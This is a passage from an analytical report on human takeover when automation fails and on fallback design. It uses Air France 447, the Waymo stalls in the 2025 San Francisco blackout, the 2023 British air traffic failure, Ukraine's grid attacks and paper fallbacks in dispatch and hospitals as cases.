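The third premise, understanding, takes time. Bainbridge reports that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who takes over suddenly has to act on minimal information. Stress makes this harder, and Sharma and Pursiainen note that in a crisis people's attention becomes more selective and they tolerate less complexity.

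In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied the out-of-the-loop problem, the difficulty people have taking over when a system that has been making decisions for them fails. They automated a navigation task to different degrees with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, and then made the program fail. Participants who understood the situation less well took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had kept more control while the program worked lost less of their understanding.

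The evidence doesn't clearly show that designers should automate only part of each task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes a simulation in which 30 participants performed best when the computer carried out the chosen actions, but only while the automation worked. They recovered less well from failures if they hadn't been carrying out the actions themselves. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* found few systematic studies of whether a medium degree of automation preserves people's skills and understanding, and those studies had mixed results.

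The fourth premise is skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of only monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may control the process like an inexperienced one. A handover usually happens because something is wrong, so it calls for more skill than normal operation. Some operators appear to resist losing their skill. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual.

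More recent evidence comes from a 2025 study in which Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and co-authors looked at four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The 19 doctors were experienced, and they continued to perform some examinations without AI. In the three months before AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI.

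A drop of six percentage points means that the doctors found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients, which would be a large loss of skill in such a short time. But the study was observational, so the patients examined without AI afterwards may have differed from the earlier group. The centres also became much busier, going from 795 examinations before the change to 1,382 after it, and haste or fatigue could explain some of the drop. The drop is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that AI weakened the doctors' skills or show how they would have coped if the AI had failed halfway through an examination.

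Whether an operator has enough time to take over depends partly on their knowledge and skill. One who understands the process can skip most of the diagnosis, but one who is out of practice with the controls will spend time correcting their own mistakes.

The sixth premise is easy to overlook because the controls are usually in plain sight. A person who takes over because data is missing may need that same data, as with the dispatcher who had no crew positions. Bainbridge also warns that operators who have practised only with computer displays may struggle if they lose those displays in an emergency. One remedy in the paper is to wire the most important instruments directly to the control room and use software only for the detail.

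All six premises have to hold, even though each may look safe on its own. If each is true 97% of the time and they fail independently, all six hold only 83% of the time. In the points example, the resulting 17% failure rate is just high enough to make a handover worse than leaving the machine in control with missing data. At 98% each, the failure rate is 11% and the handover is worthwhile. A crisis tends to lower several of these percentages at once.

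### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the French air accident investigator BEA, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 UTC, the autopilot disconnected. The flight computers switched to alternate law, which removed their protection against stalling, the loss of lift when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls.

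One copilot said "I have the controls" and the other acknowledged it. By ISO/IEC's definition, the transfer was complete and included a confirmation. But the pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet.

BEA simulated the first 49 seconds without pilot input and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with little change in pitch or altitude. The crew could have waited before acting, but they probably didn't know that.

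The pilots were poorly informed about the situation. The computers had detected that the measured airspeeds were inconsistent, but no message on the cockpit display indicated this. The display listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have suggested that the main danger was flying too fast. A continuous alert tone also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the main stall warning began. Four seconds before that warning, guidance bars that had vanished from the pilots' screens reappeared, set for a climb.

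The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. BEA cites research showing that people under a heavy workload can fail to notice an alarm, especially if it conflicts with what they see. The warning eventually stopped, even though the stall had become worse. This happened because the system treated its measurements of the wing's angle as invalid when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, the pilot responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

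The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board, but the crew had much less time than that to prevent the crash. Within a minute, the aircraft had left its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly normally. When the captain returned, about 50 seconds after the first call for help, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute and the copilots couldn't explain what had happened. The BEA judges that from about 2:12, only a very purposeful crew with a good understanding of the situation could perhaps have recovered.

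The controls worked throughout, and the left-hand display showed a valid airspeed again after 29 seconds. The copilots noticed the disconnection immediately but didn't understand it. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle a loss of airspeed readings there. They had practised the airspeed procedure a few months earlier, in a simulator exercise that had none of the many messages they saw that night.

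BEA also studied 13 earlier losses of reliable airspeed on A330s and the similar A340. The autopilot disconnected every time and every aircraft stayed within its flight envelope, which is evidence that pilots can take over. But no crew applied the procedure written for this failure, so it had never really been tested, and four crews didn't identify the problem correctly. The flights ended safely because the crews flew sensibly and the faults were fairly short.

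According to BEA, the manufacturer, airline and authorities considered the risk under control because the procedure existed and none of the 13 flights had strayed far from its path. Thirteen successes are limited evidence that handover is reliable, because even if one handover in five failed, a run of 13 successes would still happen about 5% of the time.

On a TAM flight in 2003, an A330 crew also reacted to the disconnection by moving the controls violently, sometimes as far as the stick would go. They set off the stall warning several times, but each time they pushed the nose down hard, and the aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet. Surprise and rough handling were therefore not enough to cause a crash. The crew of flight 447 also failed to act on the stall warning.

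BEA concludes that the safety model assumed a crew would first control the flight path and then diagnose the fault. If a surprise leaves the crew unable to do either, the model is in what BEA calls "common failure mode". The human fallback shared a cause of failure with the automation, because the same blocked probes disconnected the autopilot and misled the pilots.

### Repairing the handover

Defenders of human takeover can reply that the crew of flight 447 received a bad handover, and that better training, displays and warnings would fix most of what went wrong. BEA's recommendations largely support this view. The agency called for regular practice in handling an approaching stall and recovering by hand, including at high altitude, and for training in every reduced control law. It also asked regulators to consider requiring an instrument that shows pilots the wing's angle to the air. In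 2013 the FAA ordered American airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls, with a 2019 deadline.

Driving experiments also suggest that practice helps. Zhang and colleagues found that people take over faster after one previous attempt, although a second attempt within the same session doesn't show whether the skill lasts six months. Designers can immediately use the finding that requests with sound and vibration work better than purely visual ones. However, sound is not always enough, since the cockpit of Flight 447 had plenty of it.

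It is hard to train operators for surprises. Pilots in a simulator expect something to fail, and BEA notes that they more or less know which failures to expect. Bainbridge argues that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Bainbridge also finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system "to provide intelligence".

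Practice also becomes harder to justify as automation improves. An operator who faces a real handover once in five years and practises every three months does 20 exercises for each real event, and a manager could easily see most of them as waste. Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene. Where possible, operators could instead practise by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift.

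Earlier warnings give people more time, but they are also more often false. In the points example, a necessary handover saves 13 points. An unnecessary one loses 9, because the handover loses 17 points when leaving the machine in control would have an expected loss of 8. Earlier warnings stop being worthwhile when there are about three unnecessary handovers for every two necessary ones. A system can reduce the loss from unnecessary handovers by warning in two stages. The first warning would prompt the dispatcher to look at the waiting calls and crew positions, and the software would transfer control only if the fault continued. The dispatcher would then begin to understand the situation before having to take over.

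The machine could also keep doing a simple version of the job while the person catches up. On flight 447, an automatic mode that held the wings level and kept pitch and thrust steady wouldn't have needed airspeed for the first minute, and might have given the copilots time to read their instruments. This resembles the simple controller in the Simplex architecture, and seems more promising than trying to make people react faster. But it requires a holding action that is safe for at least a minute or two. An aircraft can fly level, and a port can have ships anchor. A dispatch centre can keep answering calls while a dispatcher works out where the crews are, but it can't safely delay sending a crew to a cardiac arrest.

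## When many machines ask for human help at once

The handover in the previous section involved one machine and one dispatcher, but the machines in a fleet share a small group of people. In February 2026 Waymo, America's leading robotaxi company, had 3,000 cars and about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time, or one agent for every 43 cars (*Advice, not control*, 2026). The agents don't drive. A car that is unsure what to do sends them a question, and its software can accept or reject the answer.

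One agent can serve 43 cars as long as the cars need help at different times and for unrelated reasons. An outage can give hundreds of cars the same problem within an hour. A handover may then be worthwhile for one car but not for the fleet, because each request makes the other cars wait longer. The first car might get an answer in ten seconds, while the five-hundredth waits most of an hour in the middle of a junction.

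### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire damaged a substation belonging to PG&E, San Francisco's electricity utility. The main outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power, according to Smart Cities Dive. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But they sometimes also ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days after the blackout, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It attributes the trouble to a backlog created by a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests.

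On 9 January, Waymo declined to tell the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, how many of its cars had stalled. Its representative cited trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) told the commission that 829 of its cars had driven in the blackout area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m., the company began recalling some cars because its own depots were losing power. At about 5 p.m., requests for human help rose far above their usual level, and some cars got stuck at dark junctions waiting for replies. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

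In those 11 hours the cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more when, by the regulator's definition, they couldn't proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Waymo says ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, the cars would have made at least three-quarters of their 7,000 crossings without a long stop, so a fleet can handle most junctions well and still block traffic.

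City records show that the stalled cars hindered emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Incidents peaked from 6 to 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a street near a burning building, and the dispatcher who phoned Waymo's hotline for emergency services was still on hold ten minutes later.

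Dispatchers called that hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on it, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. They were also handling about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day, so Waymo's shortage of staff left the 911 centre short-staffed too.

### Backlog or lost signal

Waymo says its cars could ask for help but its agents couldn't keep up with the requests. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that several outside experts first suspected the cars had lost contact with the agents, because the blackout also disrupted mobile networks.

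In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith offered three openly speculative explanations. The cars may have lost their wireless links, their software may have rejected everything the agents suggested, or the company may have managed its queue so badly that delays grew beyond what a shortage of agents alone would cause. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, favoured something like the third explanation and called the event an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

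The evidence so far mostly points to a backlog of requests rather than lost mobile connections. The agents could have received a surge only if many cars were still connected, and late answers would explain why most of the stopped cars eventually drove on. Patchy coverage may still have made things worse, though Waymo's answer to the regulator about the causes doesn't mention mobile service. Extra agents would shorten a queue but couldn't help a car with no signal, so a coverage problem would need a different remedy, such as a second mobile network.

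Outsiders can't easily tell how close the system was to overload beforehand. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies the office asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

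### How a queue stalls a fleet

A fleet can go quickly from normal service to a standstill. In an invented example, a thousand cars each ask for help on average once every two hours, which makes 500 requests an hour. Twelve agents can each answer 60 an hour, or 720 in total, so they are busy about 70% of the time and cars rarely wait long.

Then the traffic lights fail, and each moving car sends 4 requests for help an hour. If all 1,000 cars kept moving, they would send 4,000 requests an hour. But a car waiting for an answer doesn't reach another junction, so it sends no new requests. The number of moving cars therefore falls until the agents can answer requests as fast as they arrive, at 720/4 = 180 cars. The other 820 are stopped. The average wait is 820 stopped cars divided by 720 answers an hour, or about 1.1 hours.

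Keeping the whole fleet moving would take about 4,000/60 = 67 agents, more than five times the number on duty. The queue starts to grow well before requests rise eightfold, once cars average more than 0.72 requests an hour, 44% above the usual rate.

The collapse is fast. The number of stopped cars, S, grows at a rate of 4(1,000 − S) − 720 an hour, which gives S = 820(1 − e^(−4t)) after t hours. About 230 cars are stopped after five minutes, 400 after ten and 710 after half an hour. In San Francisco, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. In the example, a company that waited that long would have about 800 stopped cars.

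The calculation also treats the cars as independent, which makes it optimistic. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who answers a blocked car cannot get it moving until the car in front moves.

### One flight plan stops British air traffic control

The British air traffic failure of 28 August 2023 had a similar mismatch between machine and human capacity, but the operator could stop most new work before it arrived. NATS, which runs air traffic control over the UK, uses software to convert airlines' flight plans into a form its controllers can use. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) found that a single flight plan stopped the software.

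The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software looked for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace and chose DVL, the code for Deauville in France. But in the airline's original plan, DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the aircraft seemed to leave British airspace long before entering it. The software treated this as a critical error and shut itself off to avoid sending false data to controllers.

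The switch to the backup then passed it the same plan, and it failed in the same way. Both systems were down within about 20 seconds. Their separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds protected them against a fire or a broken cable, but they ran identical software, so the same plan caused both to fail. This is called a common-cause failure.

NATS argued that shutting down was the safest response because the software couldn't tell whether one plan was faulty or many. This is a reasonable defence of the first shutdown but a less convincing one of the second. The software's manufacturer agreed with hindsight that the design should not have let the backup receive a plan that had just stopped the main system.

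The software handled about 800 plans an hour at busy times, while staff typing at seven terminals could handle about 60. A store of flight data for the next four hours prevented an immediate crisis, but the data went out of date as aircraft changed speed and route and airlines changed their plans. NATS judged that after about two hours staff could no longer keep up with the changes, however much data the store held. Disruption also creates more changes, as airlines look for ways around it.

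NATS used the time to reduce traffic in steps. The software failed at 08:32. From 11:00, the company limited flights to 360 an hour, about three-quarters of expected demand. It cut the limit to 60 at 12:30, just before the stored data ran out, and to 30 at 13:00. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last restriction ended at 18:03. The failure caused no safety incidents, but the Civil Aviation Authority estimates that it affected over 700,000 people, many of them for days, and cost about £75 million to £100 million.

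Air traffic control had two advantages over the robotaxi fleet. It had two hours of usable data, whereas a car at a dark junction needs an answer at once. Aircraft that haven't taken off can also wait safely out of the way at the airport, while a stopped car can block an ambulance.

### Five ways to shorten the queue

The table shows several remedies applied to the illustrative fleet after the lights have failed. It does not account for random variation or the time each remedy takes to set up.

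| Change | Cars moving | Cars stuck | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 820 | 68 minutes |
| Requests halve to 2 an hour per car | 360 | 640 | 53 minutes |
| Twelve more agents | 360 | 640 | 27 minutes |
| One answer serves five cars | 900 | 100 | 2 minutes |
| 400 cars park before the surge | 180 | 420 | 35 minutes |

Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests. It introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and later said it was adapting them to its current scale. Its cars now receive information about regional outages so they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the example, requests would have to fall by 82%, from 4 an hour to 0.72, for the whole fleet to keep moving.

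Dropping a check is safe only if the check was rarely needed. If agents told the cars to go 9,999 times in 10,000, the check added little except delay. If agents told the cars to wait once in every 50 times, 7,000 crossings without the check would include about 140 that an agent would have stopped. The companies refuse to say how often their agents intervene, so it is hard for a regulator or the public to judge whether dropping the check is safe.

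Sharing one answer among many cars has the largest effect in the table. Waymo can now mark a whole region as blacked out, so a person can tell every car there that the traffic lights are off instead of answering the same question at each junction. This works for facts that all the cars share, but not for questions about a particular moment, such as whether a fire engine is about to cross.

A shared answer also spreads any mistake in it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The same mistake in a shared instruction could reach hundreds of cars. Shared instructions should expire quickly and leave each car free to stop for what its own sensors detect.

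Priority rules can greatly reduce the harm from waiting, even though agents answer no more requests than before. Suppose 5% of requests come from cars that are blocking a junction or an emergency vehicle, and agents always take these first. Those cars hardly wait, and the average wait for the others rises only from 68 minutes to 72. NATS staff applied a similar rule when they used their few terminals mainly to update flights already in the air, rather than enter plans for flights that hadn't left.

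Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a triage system. The system works only if the company knows which cars are in the way, and often the first person to know is a firefighter at the scene. The emergency services hotline therefore needs its own staff, who stay on it even when requests from the cars are also high.

Surge staffing is the most obvious remedy and probably the hardest to justify. NATS calculated that restoring 80% of its automatic capacity by hand would take about 200 extra staff during the seven busiest months, at £10.75 million a year, and expected them to make more errors than the software. The review panel accepted that this wasn't worthwhile, but recommended having better-qualified engineers on site at busy times, because the one who could restart the whole system was at home on the morning of the failure and took an hour and a half to arrive. Calling the manufacturer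 earlier might have helped more than the extra staff, since NATS waited more than four hours after the failure to do so and the manufacturer then found the solution in about 30 minutes.

Robotaxi companies can also borrow agents from other cities. If three cities each have 1,000 cars and 12 agents, the shared team can answer 2,160 requests an hour. The two unaffected cities need 1,000 of those, which leaves 1,160 for the city with the blackout, enough for 290 moving cars instead of 180. This modest gain disappears if the outage hits all three cities. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

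Early withdrawal removes cars before they get stuck. In the example, parking 820 cars in time would let the other 180 carry on with almost no queue. Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should help it act sooner. But a car on its way to a depot may have to cross more dark junctions and ask for more help, and in December some of the depots had no power either. Parking at the nearest suitable kerb is probably better, if the cars have enough charge to reach it. According to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026), some Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic during the gridlock of 4 July 2026.

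A storm on 18 November 2026 provided a partial test. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. A smaller fleet presumably meant fewer stranded cars, but the reduction either came too late or left too many cars on the roads.

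### California's new rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. According to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. When officials declare an area off limits, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The department can restrict the size of a company's fleet if public safety requires it. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

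The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that the department published its first draft of the rules in April 2025, so they aren't simply a response to the blackout. The 30-second limit would have helped the dispatchers who were on hold, if Waymo had met it. But it covers calls from emergency services, not requests from cars, so a company could comply while hundreds of its cars waited for an agent. The two-minute limit applies to sending the order, which a car stuck behind other cars can't follow.

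To prepare companies for such an overload, San Francisco's SFMTA asked the Public Utilities Commission to work with the DMV to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, and to have companies test them in exercises with city agencies. Exercises could measure how often each car requests help when the lights fail and how many requests an agent can answer, both of which the queue calculation had to assume. The commission's draft *Track 1A Decision* (2026), published in September, covers exemptions, permits and airports rather than emergency plans, but the wider proceeding remains open.

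## Analogue and manual fallbacks

Adding staff or sorting requests by urgency helps only while the computers and networks that carry the requests still work. When those systems fail, people need another way to do the job. An analogue fallback works without digital networks or software. Examples include paper cards for logging emergency calls, hand-operated substation switches, and voice radio.

### What counts as analogue

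A dispatch centre that loses its software could fall back on very different things, and each still depends on something.

| Fallback | Example | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Digital backup | A second server runs the same dispatch software | Power, a network, and software without the same fault |
| Manual work on digital tools | Dispatchers choose crews themselves and log calls in a spreadsheet | Power, computers, and often the same network |
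| Analogue fallback | Dispatchers write calls on cards and read them out over the radio | Staff, printed forms and charged radios |

A digital backup is quick and keeps every function, but a bad input or a virus can stop it along with the main system. Staff can also do the automated work by hand while still using computers, as British staff did when they typed in flight plans in 2023.

Joseph Cahill, a former New York City ambulance official, says that in the 1980s the city's ambulance dispatchers wrote each 911 call on an index card and read the details over the radio. The crew copied them down, found the address on a printed map and filled in a paper report for the hospital. Cahill suggests that ambulance services prepare a "technology crash cart" so that they can work this way again. Each ambulance would carry a map, pens, blank paper and report forms, and dispatchers would have call forms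 and a board showing what every crew is doing.

Tools described as analogue may still depend on computers or electrical power. Many emergency radios now send speech as data through a computer-controlled network, so they belong in the table's last row only if they can also connect directly to each other. A hand-operated switch isn't much use behind a door whose electronic lock has lost power. The only way to be sure a tool will work as a fallback is to trace everything it depends on.

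### The case for independence

Suppose a main system is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and its fallback fails 10% of the times people need it. If the two fail independently, both are down 1% × 10% = 0.1% of the time, or just under nine hours a year, so even a rather poor fallback cuts the time without service by 90%.

Suppose the main system is down 1% of the time, and one in ten of its failures also disables the fallback, perhaps because both use the same power supply. Those shared failures leave both systems down 10% × 1% = 0.1% of the time. If the fallback also fails in 10% of the remaining cases, that adds 90% × 1% × 10% = 0.09%. The total is 0.19%, or nearly 17 hours a year, almost double the 0.1% expected if the two systems failed independently. Making the fallback perfectly reliable in every other respect would still leave 0.1%, so beyond some point it is better to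 separate the two systems than to keep improving the fallback.

The main argument for analogue fallbacks is that two servers can share a software bug, a network or an intruder, while a box of index cards has none of these. However, the cards may well be in the same building as the servers, where a flood could damage both, and both need the same staff.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, applied similar reasoning to deliberate attacks in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014). The fruit is digital technology, which benefits the organisations that use it but also makes them vulnerable. Danzig argued that the US should give up some of those benefits in its most important systems. It could strip those systems down to fewer functions, which would give attackers fewer ways in, and add people and non-digital parts, which malicious code can't directly control.

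The one-in-ten figure is no longer a fixed property of the equipment when the threat is an attacker. Unlike a storm, an attacker who knows about the fallback will try to disable both systems at once. This strengthens the case for a fallback that nobody can reach through a network, and it makes past failure rates a poor guide to the next attack.

### Ukraine's hand-operated breakers

On 23 December 2015, attackers who had hacked three Ukrainian electricity distributors opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours, according to the *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, an American programme on industrial control security. The attackers had started preparing as early as May 2014, probably by sending deceptive emails.

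One of the three companies, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations for three hours from about 3:35 p.m., and the attack forced operators to switch to manual mode, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand.

The attackers tried to slow recovery by erasing software on the companies' computers and corrupting devices that passed commands to substations, so operators couldn't reconnect everything from the control room. They also flooded a call centre with fake calls, which kept customers from reporting where the power was out. In March 2016, more than two months later, Kim Zetter reported in Wired that the control centres still weren't fully working and staff were operating breakers by hand.

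The speed of a manual restoration depends heavily on how many crews a company has. If ten crews share 50 substations and need 40 minutes for each, including the drive, they finish in 3 hours and 20 minutes. Five crews need 6 hours and 40 minutes, and snow or blocked roads could easily double that. A company that has cut its field staff because it can operate the breakers remotely will have a slower manual fallback, even with the same equipment.

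The Ukrainian crews also found the equipment undamaged, because the attackers had only opened the breakers. In December 2016, another attack cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour, until staff restored it manually. Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers had also wanted to cause physical damage. Their software tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment when the current gets dangerously high. If it had succeeded, crews hurrying to reconnect the substation could have damaged it. Slowik inferred this aim from the attackers' code, and the attempt failed, but crews still have good reason to check the protection before they close a breaker.

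### Restarting a grid without its control computers

After the first attack on Ukraine's grid, American regulators and the reliability body NERC studied whether power companies could restart a grid after a blackout without their control-room computers. The federal energy regulator reported that all eight participating companies said they could (FERC, 2017).

If the control computers failed during a blackout, electricity companies would send staff to substations to read instruments and operate switches. They could start the generators that don't need outside power, and join separately restarted parts of the grid, without the computers. But the whole restoration would take longer, particularly the later steps and those that need a lot of coordination.

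A slower restart may outlast the backup batteries at substations, so FERC recommended longer-lasting power supplies. It also advised companies to check their voice channels, plan food and shelter for field staff, find other tools for analysing the state of the grid, and practise all of this in training.

Voice channels could be the tightest limit. Suppose a control room needs ten readings from each of 40 substations every 15 minutes. If each reading takes five seconds to say and write down, the 400 readings take over 33 minutes, more than twice the time available on one channel. Four readings from each substation would take about 13 minutes, which just fits. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance which four readings matter most.

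The eight companies volunteered, and FERC's team had looked for ones with significant responsibilities, relevant competence and experience of events such as hurricanes. The team read plans and drill results and visited every company, but it didn't ask anyone to run a live grid with the control computers off. The study is fairly good evidence that well-prepared companies have workable plans, but much weaker evidence about how long a restart would take or how an average company would manage.

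### A law to study older technology

In 2016, a U.S. Senate subcommittee chaired by James Risch heard testimony on the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act (*Senate Hearing 114-505*). The bill's sponsors argued that manual equipment had kept Ukraine's blackout from being worse, and that American companies should consider using simpler technology at the most critical points of the grid.

*Senate Report 116-71* describes a U.S. bill whose main provision was a two-year pilot in which the national laboratories would work with energy companies. Congress passed a version in December 2019 as part of a defence law. The law required the laboratories to evaluate ways of isolating and defending critical control systems, including analogue and non-digital controls.

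According to the Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force*, the group set up under the law evaluated technology and standards for industrial controls and identified new categories of vulnerability. In 2022, the department also published the national strategy the law had called for, on designing equipment so that a hacked computer can't cause the worst outcomes. For example, a mechanical valve can release excess pressure regardless of any software command.

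These results are useful, but most are assessments and design principles. A company would learn more from a field trial about how much slower its grid would run with analogue controls, or how many more staff it would need.

### Vermont and Oakland

Vermont's emergency services are going through an unplanned test of how they work without Valcour, the state's dispatch and records software. Valcour serves nearly all of the state's police and supports many fire and ambulance services (Putman, 2026, *Vt. takes state records management and dispatch system offline after security incident*). The state learned of a possible security threat on the night of 16 November 2026, and officials had switched the system off by the next morning. The software's vendor gave the warning, and 911 itself was unaffected (Flavin, 2026, *Vermont officials take police dispatch and records system offline*).

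In early December, Solsaa (2026) reported in *Emergency responders turn to pen and paper during cyberthreat-related outage* that police had gone back to older backup systems and that some had started recording incidents with pen and paper. Jeremy Evans, the police chief in Brattleboro, told Solsaa that responses were no slower but that officers knew less about the situation and the people involved before they arrived, which can make a call more dangerous. This is his impression, not a measurement, but it is plausible for a town where dispatchers can reach every officer by radio.

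The state hopes to have an interim system by the end of the year and to train staff on it in January, so some departments may be without the software for more than six weeks. Staff also have to type in the paper records later. If a department records 60 incidents a day for six weeks and each takes ten minutes to enter, the backlog is 420 hours, or more than ten weeks of full-time work for one person.

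Vermont's officials switched off a system that might have been compromised. If the state had had no other way to dispatch police, they would have had a strong reason to keep it running despite the risk. A fallback is therefore valuable even when the main system turns out to be fine, because it lets officials shut that system down as a precaution without stopping the service.

The failure in Oakland, California, was more abrupt. At about 8:30 p.m. on 21 October 2026, the police dispatch software froze and emergency calls stopped coming in. Calls began going to the county sheriff's dispatchers about 75 minutes later, according to *911 System Goes Down In Oakland For Unknown Reasons* (Barmann, 2026). A centre that receives 60 calls an hour would miss 75 calls in that time.

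Oakland's dispatchers then moved to the fire department's and the county's dispatch centres, and police responded only to the most urgent calls. The city's non-emergency line also had trouble, so staff told people reporting floods or major infrastructure failures to call 911, adding to the load on the borrowed centres. Russell and Kirkwood (2026) reported in *Oakland police computer-aided dispatch back online but phone service still down* that the dispatch software and internet connection were working again the following evening, but the phones still had problems.

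Sending calls to a neighbour is a digital backup, and it works well if the neighbour's network is separate. Paper cards couldn't have replaced it, because they are useless if no calls arrive. The cards might have helped during the first 75 minutes if callers had another number to ring, as callers in Whatcom County did in June.

KTVU's *Oakland 911 disruption* (2026) reported that both fibre-optic and copper lines had been damaged and that police were investigating a possible crime. One digger or vandal can cut two cables that run through the same trench, so a copper line may not be an independent route, even though it is older technology and could look like one on a diagram.

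### Hospitals on paper

Hospitals offer better measurements because they switch to paper whenever their electronic patient records are down. In 2019, Ethan Larsen, Raj Ratwani and co-authors used paper records from two American hospitals to compare these outages with normal operation. Laboratory results took 62% longer on average during outages. The figure is rough because staff had filled in the paper records inconsistently and some were incomplete.

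The 17 employees interviewed confirmed that the delays were substantial. The delays often occurred because people carried out the procedure wrongly or left out information, rather than because paper is slow in itself. An earlier study by Larsen, Ratwani and others also found problems with procedures. Among some 80,000 reports of safety problems, it found 76 linked to record-system outages. In 35 of these, staff had no procedure for the outage or didn't follow it, and they carried it out successfully in only 21.

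Staff file these reports when something goes wrong, so the 76 cases can't show how often paper works well. But the cases suggest that hospitals could fix much of the problem with better forms and more practice, without changing the technology.

### Less capacity, fewer lines

The most practical objection to analogue fallbacks is that paper can't handle as much work as software, and a crisis increases the workload. One dispatcher can keep track of many more calls and crews when software matches them than with a board and a radio. This objection is hard to dispute, but the fallback doesn't need to do the whole job. Oakland's police dropped everything but the most urgent calls, and a paper system could do the same, provided somebody has decided beforehand which calls count as urgent.

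Lost information is harder to replace. A card doesn't show that police have been to the same house three times this month and found a gun. Printing the most important records each night would recover some of this, but the printouts would be up to a day old and, because they are sensitive, would have to be locked away.

The equipment for analogue fallbacks is disappearing as well. Old copper phone lines carried power from the telephone exchange, so a plain phone worked during a blackout, but a phone connected through fibre needs electricity at the customer's end. British companies plan to close the old network by the end of January 2027. The regulator, Ofcom, expects them to offer customers who depend on a landline a backup that lasts at least an hour, which is much shorter than the twelve hours it took to end Portugal's blackout in 2025.

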